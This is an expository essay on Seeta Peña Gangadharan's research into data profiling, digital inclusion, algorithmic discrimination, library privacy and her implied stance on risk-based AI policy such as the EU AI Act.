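# Seeta Peña Gangadharan on data-driven harm, refusal and AI policy

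## Gangadharan's career and the ideas behind the work

Seeta Peña Gangadharan is an associate professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She studies how data collection by governments and companies affects poor people, people of colour, immigrants and others with a history of unjust treatment. She argues that data systems extend older injustices, often against the same people, and that better engineering cannot fix this because it leaves in place the institutions that wanted the systems. She therefore thinks communities should be able to refuse a data system as well as ask for a fairer one.

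She came to these views through media policy. Her early research examined American broadcasting rules and who gets heard when a government agency writes them. Two convictions from that period recur in her later work on data: that inviting people to take part gives them little power by itself, and that a harm that affects everybody may still be much worse for some.

### The basic terms

A *data-driven system* collects and analyses data about people to sort them, target them or make decisions about them. For example, a housing office might use one to rank its waiting list by a score computed from applicants' records. Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas, who studies how public administrations use data, point out in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019) that writers on the subject use many near-synonyms, including "algorithmic systems", "expert systems" and "machine learning".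 Here the term covers AI models as well as systems with no automation, such as a register of an ethnic minority that police officers keep by hand.

*Data profiling*, a narrower term, means tracking people and predicting their behaviour by automated analysis so that firms or governments can target or judge them. Someone who searches online for help with rent arrears and then sees advertisements for expensive loans has probably been profiled. Gangadharan's definition in *The Downside of Digital Inclusion* is similar, and stresses that the processes can run automatically and that both states and companies use them.

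*Digital inclusion* is policy and teaching meant to get people without internet access or skills online. An example is a free public library class on applying for jobs by email. In the United States, the policy is aimed mainly at poor people, communities of colour, indigenous people and migrants. Gangadharan calls them "chronically underserved communities" in *Digital inclusion and data profiling* (2012). They are also the main examples of *marginalised groups*, which are groups that have historically faced social and economic injustice. For example, a migrant family may be unable to find a flat because landlords distrust foreign names.

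*Algorithmic discrimination* is unfair treatment of a social group through an automated system. If a hiring program marks down applicants from postcodes where mostly Black families live, it discriminates even if its developers never thought about race. A system can discriminate by putting members of one group in the wrong category, singling them out, disqualifying them or predicting their behaviour badly more often than it does with other groups.

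### Stanford and the Federal Communications Commission

Gangadharan earned a first degree in international relations and communication at Stanford University and a master's degree at LSE, in the department where she now teaches. She was also an activist while she studied. SourceWatch's *Seeta Pena Gangadharan*, a wiki page that reproduces her 2007 Stanford profile, dates her involvement in independent media and public broadcasting from 1995 and names her as a co-founder of the Center for International Media Action. She then returned to Stanford for a doctorate, which took eight and a half years. In an interview, LSE's *Spotlight On... Seeta Gangadharan*, she recalls writing in her application that she did not intend to stay in academia. She partly credits her undergraduate teachers for that attitude. One of them introduced her to Gayatri Spivak, the postcolonial theorist whose best-known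 essay is about whether the least powerful people in a society can make themselves heard.

The dissertation took up a related question about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. The FCC writes many of its regulations through rulemaking. Officials publish a proposal, anyone may comment on it, and the officials then decide with considerable freedom of judgement, which lawyers call agency discretion. During the 2000s the FCC twice reconsidered its limits on how many media outlets one company may own, and ordinary people repeatedly urged it to keep them.

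In *Public participation and agency discretion in rulemaking at the Federal Communications Commission* (2009), Gangadharan questioned what many activists and scholars had concluded from such campaigns, that the rules would improve if enough people took part. An agency can receive a million comments and still side with the industry it deals with every week. Rights to comment are therefore not enough without officials who mean to decide in the public interest.

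She then looked for participation outside the agency's own procedure. She drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argues that law gets its legitimacy from free discussion among the people who live under it. Much of that discussion happens in what he calls the public sphere, in places such as meetings, newspapers, broadcasts and arguments among neighbours. People who lose out from a media merger almost always start with a grievance rather than a view on FCC rules. They may have noticed, for example, that the local station no longer reports on their part of town. They need to talk to others to find out that they share the grievance and to form an opinion about what should change.

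That opinion then has to reach the officials. The dissertation's main claim is that inclusive forums inside the political system are necessary but that, in LSE's summary of the argument, a policy's legitimacy also depends on civil society groups and media institutions outside that system. Gangadharan calls their work translation. An advocacy group might turn the grievance about missing local news into a formal comment on a proposed rule. A reporter might explain the proposed rule so that readers without legal training can form a view about it. Without such go-betweens, a forum can be open to all and still draw comments only from people who already know the language officials use.

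The officials have to listen. If they do, their discretion looks less like a danger to democracy, since it lets them act on what they have heard. Gangadharan concludes that the public and policymakers produce legitimacy together.

In *Toward a deliberative standard*, Gangadharan (2013) contrasted this "deliberative" model with two older ones. Pluralists, roughly, see participation as a contest between interest groups with the agency as referee. Communitarians see it as a way for a community to express its shared values. Pluralists and communitarians can both take the public more or less as given, while the deliberative model also covers how a public forms and how well citizens and officials can speak and listen to one another.

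Gangadharan grants that this standard for judging an agency requires a great deal of both sides. It provides no way to make an unwilling official listen. The go-betweens are also a problem because they have their own interests. In a dispute over media ownership, some of the newspapers and broadcasters that should convey the public's concerns belong to the companies whose profits are at stake.

In May 2010, while still a doctoral candidate, Gangadharan applied the argument to a current case. The FCC was about to hold a workshop on media ownership at Stanford, and in The Stanford Daily's *Op-Ed* (2010) she complained that it would probably leave out the question that mattered, which was whether any of these media, old or new, improved life in communities with severe inequalities. She expected the FCC to answer that it regulates the industry's structure and does not judge content. She replied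 that the two cannot be separated so neatly. Drawing on the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, she argued that rules about structure always favour some kinds of content. She added that the earlier ownership debates had shown how much the industry's structure affects the quality of what people watch.

She proposed small, focused discussions in which ordinary people and community representatives would test the claims of technology enthusiasts, defenders of the old media and advocates of deregulation against what their communities needed. Activists, universities and news organisations could then continue the conversation. She also wrote in the op-ed that media history often owes less to a business plan or a technical design than to a person, a community or a culture acting on a belief, an early form of an idea she later developed at length.

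Soon after finishing her PhD, Gangadharan turned to the government's new digital tools for consulting citizens. Her *Panel Statement* draws on Sherry Arnstein's classic essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of consultation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein had warned of people "participating in participation", taking part without gaining influence. Gangadharan saw the same risk in electronic town hall meetings and in President Obama's Citizen Briefing Book, an online collection of the public's policy ideas.

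### Media reform and media justice

The ownership debates also exposed a disagreement among activists. In *Media justice and communication rights*, Gangadharan (2014) gave a short history of the young media justice movement in the United States and compared it with the larger media reform movement. Both movements objected to the power of big media companies, but they disagreed about whom that power harms and how social change happens.

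Media reformers hold that when a few companies own most of the media, all citizens and consumers suffer. Media justice activists start from the social, racial and economic inequalities in particular communities and ask how the media affect the people there. Suppose one company buys a city's main newspaper and two of its television stations. A reformer would say the whole city has lost independent reporting, and would ask the FCC for a stricter ownership limit. A media justice activist might well support the limit. But if the evening news already showed young Black men mainly as suspects before the sale, limiting ownership would probably not change that.

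*From Third Cinema to Media Justice*, a separate account of the movement, makes much the same distinction between a bipartisan reform movement preoccupied with policy and a media justice movement that treated media policy as one battle within a longer struggle for racial, economic and environmental justice. The activist group Third World Majority spoke of organisers "waking up to the media abuse that assaults our communities everyday". An agency can adopt a numerical cap on ownership more easily than it can turn language of that kind into a regulation.

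An appeal on behalf of everyone can win allies in both political parties, but it can also push harms that only some people suffer to the bottom of the list. Media justice advocates keep those harms in view but ask for changes that no communications regulator has the authority to order. Gangadharan wrote about the split as an insider with friends on several sides of it, and her history reflects that access and those sympathies. She had worked with the Center for Media Justice, the Washington policy group Public Knowledge, Media Alliance, and the Prometheus Radio Project, which supports community radio.

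The same contrast reappeared in her work on data. Gangadharan and Niklas compared it with the gap they found in Europe between digital rights groups, which defended everyone's privacy, and organisations that speak for particular groups, such as Roma or migrants.

### From broadcasting to data

After Stanford, Gangadharan went to Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research centre on law and technology, as a postdoctoral associate and MacArthur Fellow. There she began a project on the tension between digital inclusion and data profiling. Her dissertation had treated inclusion as a good thing that institutions often do badly, but at Yale she asked what people are included into, since people who go online for the first time can also be tracked.

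In her 2012 article on the subject, Gangadharan reasoned much as the media justice activists did. She wrote that online surveillance affects every broadband user, but that members of underserved communities are potentially more vulnerable to its harmful effects. Showing that they do fare worse requires evidence about their actual experience, which she went on to look for. In LSE's description of her work, she accepts the value of broadband access and computer skills but insists that inclusion means little without privacy and data protection.

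From 2011 to 2014 she was a senior research fellow at the Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, where her research included work on federally funded programmes to spread broadband in Philadelphia. She also helped organise the first annual meeting on Data & Civil Rights, with danah boyd of the research institute Data & Society and Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, according to New America's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan*. The dissertation's concern with who gets heard carried over into this job, where much of her work was bringing new participants into regulatory debates about privacy and surveillance. She had planned to stay two years and says she stayed four because the time slipped by.

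She joined the LSE department in 2015, at first as an assistant professor. Data & Society's *Seeta Peña Gangadharan* also lists her as deputy head of department for research and director of a master's programme. LSE's own profile mentions neither post, so she may no longer hold them. It lists two postgraduate courses that she convenes (Media and Communication Governance, and Technology and Justice) and gives the premise of her research on automated systems as "data are people".

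She co-leads two projects. Our Data Bodies studies how data collection and data-driven systems affect marginalised communities in the United States. Justice, Equity and Technology examines what such systems mean for civil society in Europe. According to LSE, it grew out of the research on automated discrimination that she and Niklas completed between 2017 and 2019.

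## How getting online can harm marginalised people

Gangadharan argues that poor people increasingly have to go online to find work and claim benefits, and that companies and government agencies can profile them once they do. They also have fewer means than other users to avoid a profile, contest it or recover from how others use it. If all of this is true, a digital inclusion programme that brings them online without protecting them can deepen inequality, even if everything it teaches is useful.

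Many people need to get online to apply for work. By 2012, according to figures Gangadharan cites in *The Downside of Digital Inclusion*, 80% of Fortune 500 companies, including Walmart and McDonald's, accepted job applications only online. She also doubts that many poor people were ever fully offline. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks had studied poor and working-class women in a community technology programme and found that computers were already a pervasive part of their lives. Employers used computers to monitor the women at work, and caseworkers used them to keep records on the women's behaviour and cut off their benefits.

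### How lenders found subprime borrowers

In the 2012 article, Gangadharan compared older, low-tech ways of profiling poor communities with newer commercial ones, such as those used in subprime lending, the sale of expensive and risky loans to people with weak credit records. Gangadharan later wrote in a post for an LSE blog that, to find borrowers, online marketers built harmless-looking websites where visitors could work out what kind of loan they might get. Lenders also searched demographic data and bought information from data brokers, companies that trade in personal records, to pick out areas to target. Most of these areas were Latino or African American, and the industry's products there became known as "ghetto loans".

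A visitor to such a website may never learn who receives their answers. *Online Lead Generation* (2015), by the American campaign groups U.S. PIRG and CDD, explains that lenders, car dealers and for-profit schools pay "lead generators" for the contact details and browsing habits of likely customers. The buyers can use predictive models to decide what to offer each person, or to ignore those who look unprofitable.

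The subprime case is good evidence that lenders used data to steer a harmful product towards particular communities. It is weaker evidence about people who have just come online, because a lender who chooses a neighbourhood from demographic data can also reach households without a computer. The loan websites fit Gangadharan's point better, because people gave them their own details. Researchers still know little about this trade in personal details. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) describe *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* as the first empirical study of its privacy and spam risks. They tracked more than 100 health-related websites and monitored 200 phone numbers of their own to follow the data from web form to sales call.

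In *Is Big Data Spreading Inequality?*, a 2014 New York Times debate, Gangadharan warned of discrimination in lending, hiring and marketing. Jake Rosenberg of the online lender LendUp argued that new kinds of data help people with thin credit histories to borrow at all. Both can be right, because lenders can use the same data to identify reliable borrowers whom banks overlook and desperate ones who will accept bad terms.

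Gangadharan attributes the greater harm to poor people mainly to what happens after they are targeted. In a 2016 post, she granted that everyone might run the same risk of meeting a predatory company, but argued that the consequences differ. She gave a hypothetical case from a New America report in which an internet provider notices that a household has started using its connection during the working day and visiting job sites, and infers that someone there has lost a job. A payday lender that obtains this inference can offer a short-term loan just when the money runs out. A family with savings can ignore the offer or absorb the cost, but one without savings may fall into debt and have few ways out. She asked whether providers should exempt low-income customers from such analysis, though a provider would first have to work out which customers those were.

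### *Data and Discrimination*

The 2014 essay collection *Data and Discrimination*, which Gangadharan edited with Eubanks and the technology scholar Solon Barocas, covered subjects well beyond lending. Eubanks (2021) lists health, public utilities, public services and retail, and traces the collection to a 2014 session that Gangadharan organised for the International Communication Association. In one of the essays, *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination*, danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick argued that automated systems can disadvantage people because of their connections to other people as well as their own traits.

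The collection broadly argued that data-driven systems can carry discrimination into many parts of life, often without anyone intending it. Slate's *Big Data Can Perpetuate Poverty and Inequality* (2014), an article about an Open Technology Institute conference held around the same time, gives examples. In the 1970s American policymakers wanted to reduce poverty by getting people off welfare, and agencies computerised their case files partly to see whom they could remove. Later systems did this more efficiently, whether or not the people removed could support themselves. Gaps in data cause a different problem, because a poor town that cannot afford to publish its bus times may be missing from a travel app. DNA that police take from one arrested person also reveals something about that person's relatives.

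These cases are illustrations, and the Slate writers did not claim to have measured how common they are. They asked for better access to company data and for audits modelled on one from 1977, in which the US housing department found that estate agents showed fewer homes to Black customers than to white customers. In an online version, users alike in all but one trait would compare how a system treated them.

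### Inside four digital literacy programmes

Gangadharan studied what new internet users experienced. Over eighteen months in 2012 and 2013, she worked with four organisations in large cities in the north-eastern United States: a computer training centre, a senior centre, a social movement organisation and a public library system. All four mainly served low-income communities of colour. A fifth organisation had agreed to take part but ran out of money and closed.

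Gangadharan sat in on 17 classes, with 40 adult students and 5 teachers, and held individual and group discussions with more than 100 staff. She and the staff also made three teaching tools about privacy, a form of research that gives participants something practical in return. By a conservative estimate, each staff member dealt with at least 40 marginal internet users a year, or about 4,000 in all, though this figure reflects the staff's experience and not the number of people she studied. Where she could, she checked what staff told her against what users said or did.

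She also reviewed digitalliteracy.gov, a federal website where agencies, charities and companies shared teaching materials. In January 2012, 8 of its 452 resources dealt with privacy, and by March 2013, 11 of 477 did, or just over 2%. Most of the first eight covered social media settings and children's safety. None of the site's resources explained surveillance or data profiling.

The classes had the same gap, but the students brought up the subject themselves. Gangadharan sorted her findings into three themes: the concerns students had, the harms they were exposed to, and how little they could do about either. Most students were hopeful about the internet and wanted it mainly for finding information and jobs. But many expected someone to be watching, and the welfare system worried them most. Library users asked whether the staff really erased their browsing history after each session. So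 few students at the training centre wanted to email a government office as an exercise that the teachers made it optional. "People are afraid they're going to get on a list," one instructor explained. Nobody raised national security surveillance, which surprised Gangadharan.

Commercial tracking worried them less, and they knew less about it. Many could not tell advertisements from other content, and instructors at the training centre described sponsored search results as "more informative". Some students still had a fair idea of how companies tracked people. A woman at the senior centre said of companies' neighbourhood research, "If you are not in one system, you're in another."

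Some students had already had problems after giving personal information to websites. A man at the library who urgently needed a CV for an employer used a supposedly free service he found through a search. It asked for his job history and contact details page by page, then demanded payment before releasing the document. He could not pay, so he left without a CV, and the company kept his information. A student at the training centre clicked on a link in an email about job searches, entered an address, date of birth and phone number, and then got constant calls selling a distance-learning course.

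The usual ways of protecting privacy did not suit people in this position. Teachers told students to read privacy policies carefully, but students clicked past them to finish signing up for email. Someone who struggles to type a web address into the right box is unlikely to install privacy software. A few people resisted, including one man who refused to open a Gmail account when Google asked for his mobile number. More often students were resigned, like the one who said, "You're just going to have to live with it."

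### The arrest record

In the study's best-known example, an instructor at the training centre searched Google for a student's name during a class exercise, and one of the top results was the record of her arrest twenty years earlier. The information was accurate, but she had not known it was there and had no say in how prominently it appeared. An employer who searched for her might well treat the arrest as proof of a crime. Getting such a result removed or explained is difficult and sometimes impossible. The instructor later saw the episode as a chance to teach students "that there's information out there about them".

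Gangadharan (2019) told the story a little differently in her talk *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*. She said she had heard it from the instructor, that the student typed her own name, and that the record was the first result. She also dated it to 2011, before the fieldwork described in the article. The differences matter little to the argument, but they are a reminder that the story was retold from memory.

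In the talk, Gangadharan added that the search engine had defined the woman, and so had all the earlier users who searched for names like hers on the assumption that they belonged to criminals. That is possible, but neither version of the story includes evidence of why the record ranked so high. A simpler explanation is that the woman had never used the internet, so almost nothing else had been written about her online. Either way, the record was there before she took the class, so staying offline would not have prevented the harm. Her case shows how little control she had over her reputation, but the man with the unfinished CV is a better example of harm that comes from going online.

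Gangadharan acknowledged that she had not designed the study to show systematic effects. A study of four organisations in one region cannot show how often new users lose money or jobs through profiling, and she did not track where anyone's data went. She also did not compare the students with better-off beginners, who might also ignore privacy policies and fall for a fake free service. She based the claim that poorer users are less able to protect themselves partly on surveys, including one from 2005 in which people with only a high school diploma knew less about online privacy than people with graduate degrees. Her own study is strongest on what the classes left out and how students coped.

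### Do warnings keep people offline?

Supporters of broadband programmes could object that focusing so much on harm will frighten off the people who most need access. The study offers some support for this objection. One older student already limited their computer use because websites asked for too much information, and anyone who gives up email loses a way to reach most large employers. A lesson on data brokers could make a nervous beginner more anxious but no safer.

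Gangadharan told an audience in 2019 that she still held her early belief that everyone deserves internet access. In *The Downside of Digital Inclusion* she argued that most marginal internet users never face a simple choice between privacy and access, because they depend on the internet whatever they think of it. She thought this also explained why privacy and security ranked low among the reasons for staying offline in two surveys by the US Commerce Department and one by the Pew Research Center, although such risks ranked third in an FCC survey. Such surveys collect reasons only from people without broadband, so they miss people who adopted it despite their fears.

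Her reply shows that ignoring privacy does not make the fears go away, but she did not test whether teaching beginners about privacy makes them more confident. That probably depends largely on whether a warning comes with something people can do. In a September 2014 op-ed for the New York Times, which Data & Society summarises, she argued for technology that protects privacy by default, so that beginners would not have to set up the protection themselves.

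### Training librarians

Gangadharan blamed policy more than teachers for what she had seen. Inclusion programmes paid little attention to privacy, while American privacy law relied heavily on notices, on the assumption that everyone could read and act on them. But students took their questions to staff, many of whom had no answers. *Open and Shut* reported that some staff did not know what phishing was or how cookies worked, and that a few had had their own identities stolen. *Joining the Surveillance Society?* added that the organisations were short of time and money as well as expertise.

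Brooklyn Public Library, which runs sixty branches, then won a federal grant to train its staff. Before the training, Gangadharan surveyed them twice, with about 250 responses each time from a workforce of roughly 800. *Library privacy in practice* (2017) reports that 91% of respondents wanted the library to install software that protects its users' privacy, and 87% wanted it to teach users about privacy. But when six true-or-false statements tested their own knowledge, respondents gave the right answer a little more than half the time, not much better than guessing. Only 41.5% knew that a website with a privacy policy may still share a visitor's information without permission.

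Staff also worried about different things from the students in the earlier study. When Gangadharan asked what concerned them most, over half of the answers were about insecure data or its illicit use, such as identity theft, and 3.5% were about government surveillance.

Gangadharan described the training in New America's *Taking the Fight for Digital Rights to Our Libraries* (2017). Nearly 250 Brooklyn library staff took six hours of lessons on how data moves through a library and how to protect it. Some went on to teach colleagues elsewhere, bringing the total to about 450 across the New York area. Brooklyn's basic computer classes also began to include privacy skills. Both surveys came before the training, so they cannot show how much the staff learned or whether library users became safer.

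Librarians' lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. The effects of short courses fade without follow-up, and Brooklyn's annual budget had fallen from $72 million before the financial crisis to $60 million in 2015. Libraries also depend on outside companies for catalogues, e-books and databases. In 2014 a librarian and a security researcher discovered that Adobe's e-reader software was sending the company unencrypted records of which pages people had read. A trained librarian can warn readers about this but cannot change the software. According to Information Today Europe's *Privacy and the library patron*, Gangadharan said at a conference in Glasgow that trained staff can help only up to a point when their library has not thought carefully about how it protects users' data.

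There is little recent evidence on whether inclusion programmes now teach privacy, and nobody appears to have repeated the digitalliteracy.gov count in 2025 or 2026. Newer work on library privacy focuses on AI. Price (2026), in *New Report from EveryLibrary Institute*, describes a paper on AI and library privacy that reviews each state's privacy laws rather than what classes cover. The closest figures come from a survey of more than 700 library workers by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Patron Privacy Protections in Public Libraries*. More than a quarter of the workers reported a lack of staff training in protecting privacy, and more than two-thirds of the libraries gave their users no educational materials about privacy.

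## Why better technology is not enough, and what follows for AI policy

Gangadharan expects engineers to run into much the same limits as the librarians. Engineers can make a data-driven system fairer, but they cannot change the police force or welfare office that uses it. Gangadharan and Niklas proposed an alternative they called *decentering technology*, which means treating technology as one means of discrimination among many and starting from the people harmed and the institutions that harm them.

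Suppose a hiring program rejects most Roma applicants. On this approach, the first step is to find out how local employers treated Roma before they bought the program. Fixing the program may still be worthwhile, but employers who distrust Roma can reject the same people at interview.

### Fairness research and data justice

*Fairness research* is the field, largely in computer science, that tries to make automated decisions fair, accountable and transparent. One of its best-known cases is an American system that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In a blog post about their research, Niklas and Gangadharan recount that journalists at ProPublica found the system wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists also found that it more often mislabelled white defendants as low-risk.

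Engineers can measure such a gap. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the system marks as dangerous. If that rate is 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, engineers can adjust the system until the two match. But someone has to decide that this is the error to equalise, and a victims' group might care more about dangerous people whom the system misses.

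Researchers have proposed many competing criteria for algorithmic fairness, but Gangadharan and Niklas complain that they seldom explain which idea of equality the criteria reflect. They also think researchers overrate what adjusting algorithms to meet these criteria can achieve. Matching error rates across racial groups, for example, would not change how often the police arrest Black people.

*Data justice* is research and activism that judge the collection and use of data by standards of social justice. Gangadharan and Niklas are closer to this field, whose scholars consider what equality is for as well as how to define it. Some of them want the people affected to help design and govern data systems. That might mean giving Black residents seats on a board that oversees the sentencing software. Gangadharan and Niklas object that this approach still puts the data system first. If the court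 dropped the software, the board would have nothing to oversee, but judges might keep giving Black defendants harsher sentences.

Their criticism of fairness research now has support from inside the field. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark". He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection to what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms has to examine the organisation that uses it.

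### Fraser's three kinds of injustice

Gangadharan and Niklas turned to the philosopher Nancy Fraser to describe injustice without putting technology at the centre. Fraser argues that people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries mainly understood injustice as a matter of economic distribution, and therefore of class. People now also protest against disrespect and political exclusion, and they disagree about which kind of injustice matters most. Fraser calls this situation "abnormal justice".

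In Gangadharan and Niklas's account, Nancy Fraser distinguishes three kinds of injustice. *Maldistribution* is an unfair division of money, goods and services, as when a welfare office refuses poor families benefits they need. *Misrecognition* is disrespect for a group, as when police officers treat people as suspects because they are Roma. *Misrepresentation* is exclusion from political decisions, as when a government passes migrants' records to immigration officers without giving the migrants a say. Each kind can make the others worse. For example, if employers despise Roma, Roma earn less and so have less money and time for politics. Fraser's test of a just society is "participatory parity", meaning that everyone can take part in social life on equal terms.

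Gangadharan and Niklas conclude that technology aids injustice and exists alongside it, but is not at its centre. This conclusion is less well supported than the rest of their argument, because anyone who sorts injustice by class, culture and politics will find that technology is secondary. The theory alone therefore cannot show how much harm technology causes.

### What European campaigners worried about

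Gangadharan and Niklas wanted to know whether anyone outside universities already thought this way. Between August 2017 and March 2018 they interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organisations, mostly senior staff. Their project report, *Between Antidiscrimination and Data* (2018), lists nine organisations that spoke for particular groups (such as Roma, migrants or LGBTQ people), eight that worked on human rights in general, seven on digital or consumer rights and four on poverty. The first four interviewees, in a pilot, did not understand or identify with the term "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers asked more general questions about technology, data and discrimination, and followed up with questions about automation.

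Most interviewees had little to say about automated systems. They talked about police beating Roma villagers in Slovakia, hate speech, and employers who discriminated against migrants and gay people. When they talked about data, they usually meant something simpler than an algorithm.

The clearest case was in Sweden, where the press revealed in 2013 that police in the Skåne region kept an electronic list of more than 4,000 people of Roma origin, including 1,000 children. At least 70 officers could use the list, which was officially for fighting crime and enforcing immigration policy. In an internal investigation, the police admitted that officers had misused data but did not address discrimination. The state then offered each person 5,000 kronor but nothing for the ethnic aspect of the case, which the lawyer John Stauffer said upset the Roma most. His organisation, Civil Rights Defenders,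 chose a few people for a test case and combined privacy claims with discrimination claims. Niklas and Gangadharan write that courts recognised the practice as discriminatory in two rulings and ordered compensation.

Correcting errors in this register would only have helped the police find Roma more reliably. The case therefore supports the claim that some data systems should be shut down, whatever their technical quality. It cannot show how well fairness research works on predictive systems, because the register made no predictions.

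Other systems harmed people by leaving them out. Migrants in Poland often struggled to get a PESEL, the national identity number, and one interviewee described a mother who could not enrol her child in nursery because the online form required a PESEL. When she tried to explain this at the kindergarten in broken Polish, the staff remarked that she was not from Poland. In Sweden, people who changed their legal gender received a new identity number, and banks and hospitals then treated them as if they had no history. Interviewees wanted technical repairs to both systems. A better form would have helped the mother a good deal, even if the staff were just as unwelcoming.

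Many campaigners also wanted governments to collect more data about minorities. More than a third of the organisations brought this up, usually because they could not prove discrimination without statistics. One interviewee had visited special schools where about 90% of the pupils were visibly Roma, but the director said the law did not allow the school to count them. But the same figures can also help officials target a minority. Romania's census missed an estimated one million Roma, many of whom had hidden their origin for fear of discrimination.

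Anti-poverty groups did worry about automation in the welfare state. One interviewee said that some employment office staff already "behaved kind of like computers", but a claimant could still hope to appeal to their conscience. The interviewee feared that a government might program a computer to refuse as many claims as possible. Gangadharan and Niklas take this as evidence that the politics of welfare matters more than the software. A fair algorithm may not stop the welfare state from shrinking, but a claimant who loses benefits through a programming error has reason to complain about the software as well as the politics.

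### "Everyone" and particular groups

Unlike the rest, digital and consumer rights groups described surveillance and breaches of data protection law as problems for everyone, and seldom mentioned particular communities. An interviewee from one of these groups said that privacy could win support from both left and right, while discrimination was a progressive cause, and added, "We don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism." Organisations serving particular communities thought algorithmic discrimination was too remote to take time from their other work. The division resembles the one between media reform and media justice.

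The two sides sometimes wanted opposite things. When the British government proposed sharing data with energy companies to find households that could not afford heating, anti-poverty and environmental groups supported the plan, but privacy groups criticised it. In other cases they worked well together. The human rights organisation Liberty supported the Migrants' Rights Network in a legal challenge to an agreement under which the National Health Service gave the Home Office data on more than 1,297 migrants. Liberty's knowledge of data protection law complemented the network's contact with migrants who had become too frightened to see a doctor.

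### Does low concern mean little harm?

Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed people from established, professional organisations, not social movements. They say they had no groups from southern Europe, although one was Croatian, and they doubt that southern groups would have changed the results much. European news coverage of algorithmic discrimination was poor at the time, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of social media data in elections, broke only as the interviews were ending. Interviewees said little about exclusion from political decisions, so the study gives almost no support to the third part of Fraser's theory.

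The larger difficulty is that Gangadharan and Niklas conclude too much from the campaigners' lack of interest in algorithms. They call unfair machine learning a significant problem, but deny that it is the main way in which discrimination "is or will be practiced". Interviews about campaigners' priorities cannot establish that, least of all for the future. People who lose out through an algorithm may never learn that one was involved, so they do not complain. One interviewee, who was working on a case about software that searched for tax and welfare fraud, suspected that it used people's neighbourhoods as a clue to their ethnicity, but could not find out which factors it used. If someone working on such a case could not tell whether the software discriminated, other campaigners' lack of concern is poor evidence that it did not.

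In the 2018 report, Gangadharan and Niklas treated the lack of engagement largely as a gap in knowledge, and recommended training, technical staff and cooperation between digital rights and anti-discrimination groups. A year later they also saw it as sensible, because many of these organisations could "see through" technology to the institutions behind it. Some probably could, but an organisation that has never looked into algorithms has not judged how much they matter.

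Concern seems to have grown since then. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR), which took part in the study, later joined 150 organisations in calling for a stronger EU law on AI, according to ENAR's *The EU AI Act Must Limit Surveillance*. The European Anti-Poverty Network, another participant, signed a civil society statement, published by AlgorithmWatch, on the law. Signing a statement takes little effort, but both organisations evidently came to see AI as part of their work.

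### From guidelines to abolition

Gangadharan has also helped write guidelines that a strict critic of technical remedies might dismiss. She co-wrote *Ten simple rules for responsible big data research* (Zook, Barocas and colleagues, 2017), an editorial with thirteen authors that came out of a two-year project funded by the US National Science Foundation. The first rule is to "acknowledge that data are people and can do harm". One of the editorial's examples is Amazon's use of postcodes to plan same-day delivery, which gave Black residents of some American cities less access to the service even though the data seemed neutral. Another is maps that communities make to assert their rights to land, which outsiders can reuse to find places to redevelop.

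The remaining rules include protecting people from reidentification, designing systems that others can audit and, last, knowing when to break the rules. Becker's Hospital Review lists them in full in *10 guidelines for ethical data research*. The editorial ends by saying that responsible research is "not about preventing research". Gangadharan was one of thirteen authors and may not have agreed with every line, but she was evidently willing to improve data practices from within.

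In the blog post on the European study, Niklas and Gangadharan suggested using the assessments that EU data protection law requires for risky uses of data. They also recommended a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, that would help communities judge whether a public agency should use an algorithm at all.

Her position had become more radical by 2021. *An equitable society depends on holding Big Computing firms to account*, published that year, is her closest to a general statement on AI policy. It argues that the search for technical "fairness" in AI draws attention away from questions of freedom and control. "Big Computing" refers to companies, such as Google and Amazon, whose computing services other institutions increasingly depend on. A welfare office that runs on such a service gradually loses the ability to operate without it, and the people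 who depend on the office have to accept the service too.

Policing was her main example. In the year before the pandemic, British police were nearly ten times as likely to stop and search Black people as white people. She argued that databases of suspected gang members, facial recognition and crime prediction make it easier to continue such profiling and harder to prove it. She also imagined companies taking over police intelligence work, and the rules that restrain police officers might then no longer apply. Auditing datasets would not solve this, so she proposed abolishing some tools, planning ways out of contracts with suppliers, and strengthening public services for the people the state now polices and punishes.

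The essay gives technology companies a larger role in injustice than the 2019 article did. The two accounts are consistent if the companies are themselves counted as institutions, with power over the public bodies they supply. But that makes it harder to see technology as just an addition to older forms of discrimination, because the companies get their power from controlling the technology.

### Risk-centred AI policy

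*Risk-centred AI policy* ranks AI systems by the likelihood and size of the harm they may cause and sets duties by rank. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. It places few or no duties on minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, and stricter ones on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also bans a few uses. Risk-centred policy mostly manages systems that people already use, whereas policy on catastrophic risk aims to prevent huge disasters, such as humans losing control of a very capable AI.

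We found no statement by Gangadharan on the AI Act or on catastrophic risk, though she may have made one. We can only infer her views on both from her published work.

The Swedish register was a plain list, so a law about AI would probably not have covered it. Gangadharan might see this as a gap in the AI Act. Civil Rights Defenders could challenge the register because data protection and human rights law apply whether or not a system is automated. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the related criticism that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the rights-based approach of EU data protection law.

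The legal scholar Martin Ebers, by contrast, argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulation by risk is the right approach because it avoids over-regulation. He thinks parts of the Act do not follow this approach properly, but that the EU can correct this when it puts the law into practice. Ranking by risk is compatible with some of what Gangadharan wants, since the Act's bans resemble her proposal to abolish certain tools. The disagreement is more about who does the ranking and whether they look at the institution as well as the software.

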